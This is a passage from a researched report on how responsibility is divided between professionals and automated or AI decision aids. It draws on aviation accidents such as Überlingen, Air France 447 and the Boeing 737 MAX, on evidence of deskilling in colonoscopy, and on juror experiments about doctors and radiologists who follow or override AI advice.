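Students' sense of their own contribution correlated strongly with the measured share (0.94), but it depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. They rated whether they had used the light, relied on it more than on themselves, or could have done as well without it, which are questions about contribution rather than moral responsibility. They also answered a separate question about whether a person aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Weak inspectors who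 had used the good system in the first experiment rated this 4.3 on average, and their own contribution 2.5. Douer and Meyer rescaled the answers before comparing them and found similar patterns. The comparison of the original scores is rough because they come from different questions, but they suggest that people may hold someone responsible for a process even when that person adds little to it.

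### A larger share is not always a better one

The doctor described earlier departs at random from 10% of a system's recommendations. If the system is right 95% of the time, the doctor is wrong in 14% of cases and has a share of 0.47. The pilot who overrides only when a crew member can see the engine is wrong in 4.2% of cases and has a share of about 0.09. By this measure, the doctor contributes about five times as much as the pilot, even though the doctor only adds noise and the pilot improves on the system.

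A doctor who ignored the system's advice and tossed a coin would have a share of 1. One who always did the opposite of what the system recommended would have a share of 0, because the advice would predict every action perfectly. By definition, the share measures how independent the operator's action is of the system, not whether the operator used that independence well.

The measure is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot apportion responsibility for a particular accident. Douer and Meyer contrast it with an earlier model of responsibility for a single past event. In that model, a person's causal responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make the person's action decisive. If a pilot shuts down a healthy engine on false advice, the action is already decisive, so N is 0 and the pilot's responsibility is 1. The same pilot's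 average share might still be only 0.08, since it measures how much the pilot usually adds to the system's advice.

Neither figure measures blame. Douer and Meyer warn that operators who contribute very little may face unjustified liability, which is a fair concern when they could not have contributed more. But an operator who approves every recommendation without reading it and one who checks each carefully and finds no reason to object both have a share of 0. If a small share reduced blame, operators could protect themselves by checking less. A court or employer would also need to know what the operator could have noticed and had a duty to look for.

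### Losing the ability to override

The calculations so far treat the operator's accuracy as fixed, but it may decline when a system does most of the work. If the pilot's accuracy fell from 85% to 75%, the system would be right in 86% of disagreements instead of 77%. Wrongly following the system would then have to do 6.3 times as much harm as wrongly overriding it before an override made sense. A less skilled pilot therefore has more reason to defer to the system, which leaves the pilot with less practice.

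*The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (Casner, 2014) looked for such a decline among airline pilots. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation, and the researchers recorded significant errors in speed, altitude or course. The pilots first lost the autopilot but kept the computer's instructions, then had to work from instrument readings, and finally had to keep track of their position in their heads, according to Inside Science.

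The pilots had kept their instrument-scanning and aircraft-control skills reasonably well but had more serious problems with cognitive skills. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner suggests that pilots may keep these cognitive skills better if they stay actively engaged in supervising the automation. NASA slides that cite the study also list recalling procedures and reasoning through steps as skills that need regular practice.

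This pattern is a problem for overrides because the professional must first recognise that something is wrong. A pilot may be able to fly well by hand but not notice that the aircraft is in the wrong place. However, the study was small and compared performance at different levels of automation, not the same pilots before and after years of using it. It is therefore better evidence of which skills were weak than of how much automation had weakened them.

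In medicine, the most prominent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. The software was then on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

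Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. After it arrived, they did so in 22.4% of 648 procedures performed without it. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a decline remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. With the software on, the rate was 25.3%, which was not significantly different from the original rate. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed.

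The study was observational, so something other than the software may explain the decline. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and the doctors may have been busier or seen patients with fewer growths. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, and the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

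Even if the software caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much over such a short period, which helps them rule out a general trend over time. But the same argument makes rapid deskilling less plausible. The doctors may instead have grown used to the software's help and paid less attention on days without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible, but the study did not measure any of these.

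A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find lasting harm. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of similar software. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using the software and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before.

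The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so a temporary loss of vigilance could explain both results. But the Norwegian trial could have missed a modest decline, and it did not count small growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, treats the findings as reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors' natural improvement over three years could hide a loss of skill.

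In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that "skill reallocation" need not be harmful. Doctors who spend less effort spotting growths might spend more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. In reply to this and other letters, the Polish team said it had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not definitive conclusions.

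Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and schedule regular practice with it switched off. Practising this way on real patients could mean missing growths the software would have caught, so simulation seems preferable where it is realistic enough. Doctors can arrange little of this on their own. If a hospital provides neither practice nor measurement, its doctors may keep the right to override the software without knowing whether they still have the skill to do so.

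## How have cockpit rules and accident inquiries divided responsibility between pilot and machine?

The law gives pilots the last word, whereas a hospital can grant or withdraw its doctors' right to override software. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the rules of the air, gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft. Its rules also make that pilot responsible for operating the aircraft lawfully, "whether manipulating the controls or not". The phrase applies whether the co-pilot or the autopilot is flying. European Union rules repeat it almost word for word.

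The American regulation, 14 CFR 91.3, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and gives the pilot final authority over it. The pilot may depart from the flight rules as far as an emergency requires, but the authorities can then ask for a written report.

In Hart's terms this is role responsibility, and it comes with a duty to explain oneself. The rules do not address whether a pilot who had the authority also had the information to use it, so they cannot settle who is to blame for an accident. American judges decided early on that automation does not reduce a pilot's duty. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), a case about a collision between a small plane and an Army fighter, a federal court in Ohio held that those in charge of the fighter had to keep a lookout even while it was on autopilot.

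### A machine that pilots must obey

The rules require pilots to follow the instructions of one system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft, estimates how soon each will come closest, and warns the crew in two stages. A traffic advisory prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which at cruising height comes about 35 seconds before the closest approach.

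When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew receives a resolution advisory to climb and the other receives one to descend. Each advisory is safe to follow only if the other crew does not fly against its own. A pilot who flies against an advisory therefore makes the obedient crew's manoeuvre unsafe too, whereas a doctor who rejects a program's diagnosis affects one patient's treatment.

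In 2002 the rules did not yet make clear what a pilot should do if a controller and TCAS gave opposite instructions. On the night of 1 July, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev with 69 people aboard and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, was handling that airspace from Zurich, where one controller was working two positions while his colleague rested. Skyguide had tolerated this practice for years. Maintenance work had disabled the radar's visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not get through by phone. The Zurich controller was busy with a late arrival at another airport and did not notice the conflict until less than a minute before the collision.

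| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS gives a traffic advisory | TCAS gives a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS tells the crew to climb | TCAS tells the crew to descend, and they do |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the crew keep descending | |
| 22 | | TCAS tells the crew to descend faster |
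| 13 | | The crew report that they are descending on TCAS |
| 8 | TCAS tells the crew to climb faster | |

In the Tupolev's cockpit, a co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller could not see the advisories on his screen and did not take in the Boeing crew's report. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. The two aircraft collided, and all 71 people aboard them died.

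In findings published in 2004, Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, gave two immediate causes: the controller had noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew had descended against the TCAS advisory. It also criticised Skyguide's management for the night staffing, and the aviation authorities for how they had introduced TCAS. ICAO's rules, national rules, the manufacturer's manual and the airlines' instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual stressed obedience to controllers and treated TCAS as an additional aid.

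The Tupolev's crew therefore helped cause the collision, but it is hard to say that they neglected their duty. Porter and colleagues require that a duty be clear and not conflict with the person's other duties, and the crew's duty met neither condition. The crew also had only half a minute, at night, to decide which of two normally reliable sources was wrong.

In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three managers received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth employee received a fine. The controller never stood trial. Vitaly Kaloyev, whose wife and two children had died in the Tupolev, had killed him at his home in 2004.

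Japanese courts dealt with a similar conflict differently, holding the people who gave the mistaken order criminally liable. In January 2001 a trainee controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one to descend. Its captain obeyed despite a TCAS instruction to climb. The aircraft narrowly missed each other, but the last-second manoeuvre injured about 100 people. In 2010 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the convictions of the trainee and the supervisor. Neither country's courts punished a pilot for following the controller instead of TCAS.

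### When the controller's duty lapses

ICAO tightened its procedures in 2003. A pilot who receives a resolution advisory must now follow it immediately, "unless doing so would jeopardize the safety of the aeroplane". The pilot must do so even if a controller has given a conflicting instruction, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Stall, wind-shear and ground-proximity warnings take priority over TCAS. Seeing another aircraft is not in itself a reason to disregard the advisory, because a different aircraft may have triggered it.

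The rules for controllers changed to match. Once an aircraft leaves its cleared path to comply with an advisory, or its pilot reports one, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft that the manoeuvre affects, and must not try to change its path. The controller becomes responsible again after acknowledging the crew's report that they have returned to their clearance, or when the crew report that they are returning to it and accept a new clearance.

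Here a rule moves responsibility during an event. For perhaps a minute the controller has no duty to keep the aircraft apart. That duty does not pass to TCAS, which in Porter and colleagues' terms can have only a task. The pilot has the duty to fly the instruction accurately and keeps the authority to refuse if following it would be dangerous in itself. The people who designed, tested and approved the system are responsible for whether the instruction is a good one. A pilot who obeys and still collides has a full justification, but one who disobeys on a hunch would find that decision hard to justify.

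Requiring pilots to follow a TCAS resolution advisory is reasonable because they rarely have better evidence in the seconds available and because the two crews must coordinate their actions. Few other decision-support systems meet both conditions, so a hospital could not cite aviation to justify requiring its doctors to follow diagnostic software.

Pilots do not always obey resolution advisories, however. Kuchar and Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007) that only 13% of pilots' responses around Boston were as quick and strong as the designers had assumed. In 63% the pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or gently, and in 24% they went the opposite way. Some of them may have had the other aircraft in sight. These figures are about two decades old and come from one busy area, so they are a poor guide to present behaviour.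 The airlines' association IATA and the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL have since published guidance on measuring compliance from recorded flight data, which lets an airline find slow responses as well as refusals.

Engineers have also allowed for pilots who do not follow TCAS advisories. A later version of the software, compulsory on airliners in the European Union since December 2015, can detect that one aircraft is not following its advisory and reverse the instruction to the other. Airbus has developed an autopilot mode that flies the advisory itself, which regulators first certified on the A380 in 2009. The crew supervise the manoeuvre and can still disconnect the autopilot. In this mode, TCAS is closer to controlling the aircraft than to advising the pilot, and a pilot's failure to respond is no longer the main risk.

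### Air France 447

TCAS gives pilots one clear instruction, but the crew of Air France flight 447 had unreliable instruments and several alarms, and had to work out for themselves what was wrong. On 1 June 2009 their Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls then climbed until the aircraft stalled, and it fell into the ocean about four and a half minutes after the probes iced over, killing all 228 people aboard.

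The crash of Air France Flight 447 was mainly a failure of automation that had been flying the aircraft, but the crew were also receiving advice. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in 2012 that the pilots never recognised the stall. The stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed fell too low for the computers to treat as valid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning could start again. The flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times, and the BEA thought it might have led them to believe that their actions were appropriate. A pilot who trusted these cues could understandably have done the wrong thing.

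The criminal case took almost 17 years to reach an appeal judgment. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, but appeal judges sent it to trial in 2021. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. The Paris court of appeal heard the case again from September to November 2025. On 21 May 2026 it convicted both companies and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to its published key points (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

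The two courts disagreed mostly about causation. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the trial court had found errors of "imprudence" by the companies but no indisputable causal link between those errors and the accident. The appeal court held that the companies' negligence had certainly contributed to the accident, though indirectly. That was enough to convict them because, under French law, a company that indirectly causes a death can be convicted for ordinary negligence, while an individual must have committed a serious fault.

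The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists four faults by Airbus:

- The aircraft's fault display gave no general message explaining the origin of the failure in its first seconds. The court thought that Airbus should have added one after the first incidents involving three probes.
- Airbus had not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident. Experts told the court that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.
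- It kept the probe failure in the category "major" instead of "hazardous". The higher category would have allowed the European regulator to order changes to procedures and training, and the aircraft could have been grounded.
- It was slow to pass on what it knew to airlines, which delayed better training.

Air France's faults were similar. It had not trained the crew suitably for this failure and had made too little use of reports from its own crews, who had repeatedly encountered this kind of icing in 2008 and 2009. Confidential reporting, which Whitby praised, only works if someone acts on the reports.

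The court did not rule out pilot error, but it rejected the argument that such errors had broken the chain of causation. The presiding judge said the trial court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred", according to an AFP report carried by ETV Bharat, *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). She said "nothing can be held against" the pilots, and the court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible".

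Taken literally, that last phrase is hard to reconcile with the reasoning, because if the pilots' actions were links in the chain, the pilots were among the causes. The phrase makes more sense as a statement about blame: the crew made mistakes, but the companies had not given them the knowledge to avoid them. Whitby's account of the Toulouse test flight raised the same knowledge condition, but this case adds a finding about who was at fault for the crew's ignorance.

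The pilots may still have deserved some blame. Other crews had met the same icing and landed safely, which suggests that a well-trained pilot could cope with it. The court concluded from the same incidents that the companies had had plenty of warning. Both inferences are reasonable, and their weight depends on how closely the earlier incidents resembled this one.

The judgment is not final. Airbus announced in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, and objected that the judgment contradicted the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Air France is also appealing. The Court of Cassation reviews points of law, so the question of indirect causation may matter more there than what happened in the cockpit.

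On 28 September 2026 another Paris court convicted an airline over its crew's preparation. HotNews.ro's *O companie aviatică din Europa găsită vinovată pentru omor din culpă*, relaying a Reuters report, describes the case of Swiftair, a Spanish company whose aircraft crashed in Mali in 2014, killing 116 people. The crew had left the anti-icing system off. The court rejected some of the prosecution's claims about training, but found that the captain's skills had not been properly checked and that the crew had flown too few refresher flights after a break. That judgment isn't final either.

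### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had to counteract software that most of them did not know existed. The software, called MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. It relied on a single sensor at a time and could act repeatedly, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. False sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

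Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise any MCAS malfunction as a familiar fault in the horizontal stabiliser and switch off the motor that moved it. The system's safety therefore depended partly on the crew, although nobody had told them so. Investigators later questioned Boeing's assumption. The US National Transportation Safety Board issued recommendations on certification assumptions and on how crews respond to several alerts at once, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*.

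The evidence on what pilots could have done is mixed. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same problem on the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, they cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand, and they switched the motor back on. American investigators complained that the final Ethiopian report did not adequately cover the crew's performance.

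*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a decision by the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, attributed the crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to MCAS. This wording makes the pilots' lack of knowledge the immediate cause but traces it to Boeing, whereas "pilots' unfamiliarity" alone would read as a finding of pilot error.

In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, not manslaughter, alleging that two employees had misled the aviation regulator about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts charged and made a deal to avoid prosecution. In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the deal. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026).

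In May 2025 Boeing made a new agreement worth $1.1 billion, and O'Connor dismissed the charge that November. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he said he had no authority to refuse, although the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". The appeals court denied the families' petitions on 31 March 2026. In May, Curley (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* that the court had refused to rehear the case. In 2022 a jury had acquitted Mark Forkner, a former Boeing chief technical pilot and the only individual prosecutors charged.

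Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the families, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that if Boeing had been open with the regulator, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes. Cassell is an advocate, but O'Connor accepted that the passengers and crew were victims of the alleged crime, which under the statute means that it directly harmed them. The French court described the same chain, from information withheld by a company to an unprepared pilot.

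Boeing's civil liability is much less disputed. It conceded in 2019 that MCAS had contributed to the accidents and has settled nearly all the lawsuits. Blick's *Crash d'Ethiopian, Boeing condamné à 29 millions de dollars* lists the three jury awards so far, all over the Ethiopian crash: $28.45 million in November 2025, $49.5 million in May 2026 and $29 million in August 2026. At the May trial, Boeing's lawyer said the only disagreement was over the amount. By then, two funds under the agreements with the Justice Department had set aside a further $944.5 million for the families.

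MCAS is only partly comparable to decision support because it gave the pilots no advice they could decline. The MAX crews had to overpower the system or switch it off while the aircraft was diving, so they have a stronger excuse under the freedom condition than most users of advice. The knowledge condition applies more directly to decision support. A company that sells diagnostic software and knows it fails on certain patients controls whether doctors can anticipate those failures, much as Boeing did with MCAS and Airbus with the probes.

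### Who absorbs the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish named the unfairness that many people saw in such accidents. She compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had limited control over the system takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Air France 447 is one of her examples. In earlier work on the history of autopilots, she and Tim Hwang found that control of aircraft had shifted towards automation while the pilot was still expected to take responsibility.

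Holford, who writes on the ethics of cockpit automation, makes a similar criticism of the rules. The rules still give pilots ultimate responsibility and final authority, but he argues that in practice automation has taken over much of their decision-making and left them less able to respond well to unexpected events. He calls this mismatch a dissonance.

One remedy would be to shift some responsibility from pilots to the technology. Holford warns that pilots with less responsibility may lose skills even faster, and that the technology copes badly with unforeseen situations. He also thinks automation presents the world through fixed categories that can hide what matters, and prevents pilots from using reflexes that come with long practice. He would therefore redesign cockpits so that pilots regain enough control to match their responsibility.

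More control would not always have been enough. The pilots of Air France 447 were flying by hand but did not understand what the aircraft was doing. Casner's simulator study likewise found that pilots' manual skills had held up better than their ability to keep track of the situation. Holford's remedy would help only if the redesign and the accompanying training also improved pilots' understanding of what the aircraft was doing.

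There is also good evidence that pilots have enough control to bear substantial responsibility. In 2008 false sensor data caused the computers of a Qantas A330 to pitch its nose down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people, but the crew kept control and landed. The day before the Lion Air crash, another Lion Air crew coped with MCAS. Inquiries into fatal accidents miss most such rescues, so a theory based on accidents will underestimate what pilots contribute. But a successful rescue does not show that every crew could have managed one, and the crew that coped with MCAS had an extra pilot in the cockpit, which no rule required.

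The court that convicted Airbus and Air France absolved the pilots altogether. That conviction and Boeing's payments seem to contradict Elish, but the pilots in these accidents were dead, so prosecutors could only pursue somebody else. When a pilot survives, things may go differently. Michel Asseline was flying an Airbus A320 that crashed at an air show at Habsheim in 1988, killing three passengers. He blamed the aircraft's systems, but the official investigation found that he had flown too low and too slowly, and he went to prison for manslaughter. If the investigators were right, this was ordinary pilot error and not an example of a crumple zone. The case shows that a pilot who blames the machine carries a heavy burden of proof.

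Elish's idea is therefore more useful as a warning about how companies and investigators may describe an accident than as a rule about who will be held liable. Airbus and Air France blamed pilot error throughout the French proceedings, and for most of 17 years no court held them criminally responsible. The families had to wait for the result, and the pilots' reputations remained in question until then. Psychologists have separately tested how far people in general are inclined to blame an operator who follows or overrides a machine.

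### AI in the cockpit

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for AI in aviation and has surveyed aviation professionals about its use. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports the survey, in which respondents judged eight hypothetical uses of AI. In one, AI helped pilots with a go-around, when they break off a landing and climb away. Others concerned the loss of skills and working with AI as a team.

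On average, the respondents had no clear view either way on whether they were comfortable with, trusted or accepted these systems. But two-thirds rejected at least one of the eight uses. Their reasons included accountability, doubts about performance, threats to their professions and the need for human oversight. The respondents strongly favoured regulation in every case and wanted EASA to lead its oversight. Opinions about imagined systems may change once people have used real ones, so the survey is more useful as a list of concerns than as a forecast of how pilots will behave.

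EASA plans to use the results in its rulemaking on "artificial intelligence trustworthiness" (RMT.0742). Its guidance already sorts AI by how the work is divided, into systems that assist a person, systems that work with a person as a team, and more advanced automation. In November 2025 it published a first set of proposed specifications under this task, covering the assurance of AI systems, human factors and ethics. If the final rules follow this approach, a manufacturer will have to consider, before a system enters service, what the pilot can understand and do. That would move part of the question of responsibility from the accident inquiry to certification, the stage at which Airbus's classification of the probe failure and Boeing's silence about MCAS caused harm.

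Pilots' unions want pilots to keep their authority but reject the idea that it makes them solely answerable. The French airline pilots' union, the SNPL, welcomed the conviction of Airbus and Air France and said it was "unacceptable to place responsibility for the outcome of this accident solely on the pilots", according to WTOP News' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026). The European Cockpit Association and the American union ALPA campaign against replacing one of the two pilots with automation. In 2025 EASA concluded that current evidence could not show that flights with a single pilot at the controls are as safe as flights with two.

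The unions' position is consistent if pilots' authority gives them a duty to act well on what they know, and manufacturers and airlines have a duty to make sure pilots know enough. That division of duties would answer the charge that the unions want authority without blame, though they do have an interest in protecting jobs.

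## Is a professional blamed more for following or for overriding?

The French judges who cleared the pilots of Air France 447 had years of expert evidence about what the crew could have known, but jurors, patients and newspaper readers usually judge with much less. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have given such people short accounts of a professional who received advice from a machine, and asked how much blame the professional deserves. Participants have mostly blamed professionals more for overriding good advice than for following bad advice. The size of the difference varies a lot, and part of it seems to depend on what people assume about the machine.

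### Doctors with diagnostic aids

In *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo and Pezzo, 2006), 59 undergraduates read about a doctor who made a correct or incorrect diagnosis, with or without a computer aid. If the doctor had used the aid, students judged a correct diagnosis less favorably and an incorrect one less harshly.

A second experiment, with 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates, dealt only with bad outcomes. The doctor agreed with the aid, followed it against his own opinion, overrode it, or had no aid. Participants found less fault with a doctor who agreed with the aid or followed it than with one who had no aid. They found about as much fault with a doctor who overrode the aid as with one who had none. Jovchevski and colleagues consider it especially troubling when operators follow a system despite contrary evidence, but these participants blamed a doctor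 less for doing something similar, giving up his own opinion to follow the aid.

A doctor who gains this protection may lose some reputation. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, asked students to imagine being a patient with a possible ankle fracture or blood clot. They ran a similar experiment with 74 patients in a clinic's waiting room. In a fourth experiment, 131 medical students read about a doctor who heeded an aid, defied it by treating more or less aggressively, or used none. In each experiment, participants rated the doctor without an aid as the best diagnostician. Perhaps people attribute part of the decision to the computer, which would reduce both the doctor's credit and fault.

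In the most realistic of the early studies, the same researchers sent a filmed malpractice trial on DVD to 1,000 American adults eligible for jury service, and 655 returned usable answers. The film had eight versions. In all of them, a doctor had to decide whether to operate for suspected appendicitis, and the patient suffered the same harm. In some versions, the doctor used the Alvarado score, which indicates how likely appendicitis is.

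Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008) report in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* that jurors were more likely to side with the doctor if his decision fitted the symptoms. Whether he had used the aid did not affect the verdict. But among jurors who found him liable, those who had seen him override the aid wanted a heavier punishment than those who had seen him follow it.

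An earlier conference report, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006), also described an effect on verdicts, with jurors more likely to find against a doctor who ignored a score indicating that appendicitis was probable. The abstract of the published paper does not repeat this, so the result about punishment, which comes from the 249 jurors who found the doctor liable, is safer to rely on.

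### Accepting or rejecting an unusual treatment

Malpractice law has traditionally favoured doctors who give customary treatment, so legal scholars worried that doctors would be afraid to accept an AI system's advice to do something unusual. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether potential jurors would punish doctors for accepting such advice.

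In the scenario, a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer consults the hospital's AI system about the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommends either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg. The doctor either follows the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with higher ratings implying less liability. The researchers excluded about a third of the participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks, which left 1,356 American adults.

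Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with Americans, German laypeople and German doctors (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included doctors because German courts appoint medical experts whose opinions often decide a case. The table lists both studies' average ratings by the dose the doctor gave.

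| Participants | Standard dose, following the AI | Standard dose, overriding the AI | High dose, following the AI | High dose, overriding the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 Americans (2020) | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 Americans (2023) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The German doctors' rating of 6.07 appears in the paper as 60.07, evidently a misprint on a seven-point scale.)

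For the same dose and the same harm, every group gave a higher average rating to the doctor who had followed the AI. In the 2020 sample, following the AI raised the doctor's average rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points whatever the AI had recommended. When the AI recommended the standard dose, a doctor who accepted the advice got both increases and one who rejected it got neither. When the AI recommended the high dose, the doctor could get only one of them. Accepting and rejecting the high-dose advice therefore received similar ratings, though accepting it was rated slightly higher in 2020.

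The American results in 2023 showed the same pattern, but the AI's support made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. Tacconelli and colleagues treat this as a successful replication, which is right about the pattern but hides how much smaller the effect was. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the difference may come from using another survey company to recruit participants.

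The German results are less clear. German laypeople hardly distinguished between following and overriding when the doctor gave the high dose. German doctors clearly distinguished between them only with the high dose, and rated accepting unusual advice as highly as accepting standard advice. The doctors were also more lenient overall, but they came from four academic hospitals and may not judge as experienced court experts would.

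The scenario always ended in harm, so the AI's advice was bad whenever the doctor accepted it and good whenever the doctor rejected it. Tobia and colleagues point out that the AI had therefore been wrong in both of the best-rated cases. Participants did not judge doctors more harshly for following advice that turned out to be wrong.

### When the AI found what the radiologist missed

In a study by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. The researchers varied what the AI had found but kept the radiologist's mistake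 the same.

In the brain case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI. Half did when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Compared with having no AI, overriding a correct one therefore made the radiologist's legal position considerably worse, while missing the bleed along with the AI perhaps made it slightly better.

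AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged radiologists who had disagreed with the AI more harshly, but less so if they had learned how often the AI made mistakes. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" that gets everything right until they are told otherwise.

That explanation fits less well when the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed. In that case, participants who learned the AI's false omission rate (the share of scans it passes as normal that are actually abnormal) sided with the patient only a third of the time, compared with half for those who didn't. If people had assumed the AI was nearly perfect, its agreement should have given the radiologist a strong excuse, and learning about its errors should have weakened that excuse. Participants may instead have taken the figure as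 a reminder that some bleeds are hard to see and that any reader will miss a few.

A follow-up published in March 2026, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, kept the brain case and had the AI find the bleed every time. Of 142 people who read that the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. Of another 140 who read that the radiologist interpreted the scan alone first and then again with the AI's result, 52.9% sided with the patient, close to the share in the earlier experiment when no AI was used.

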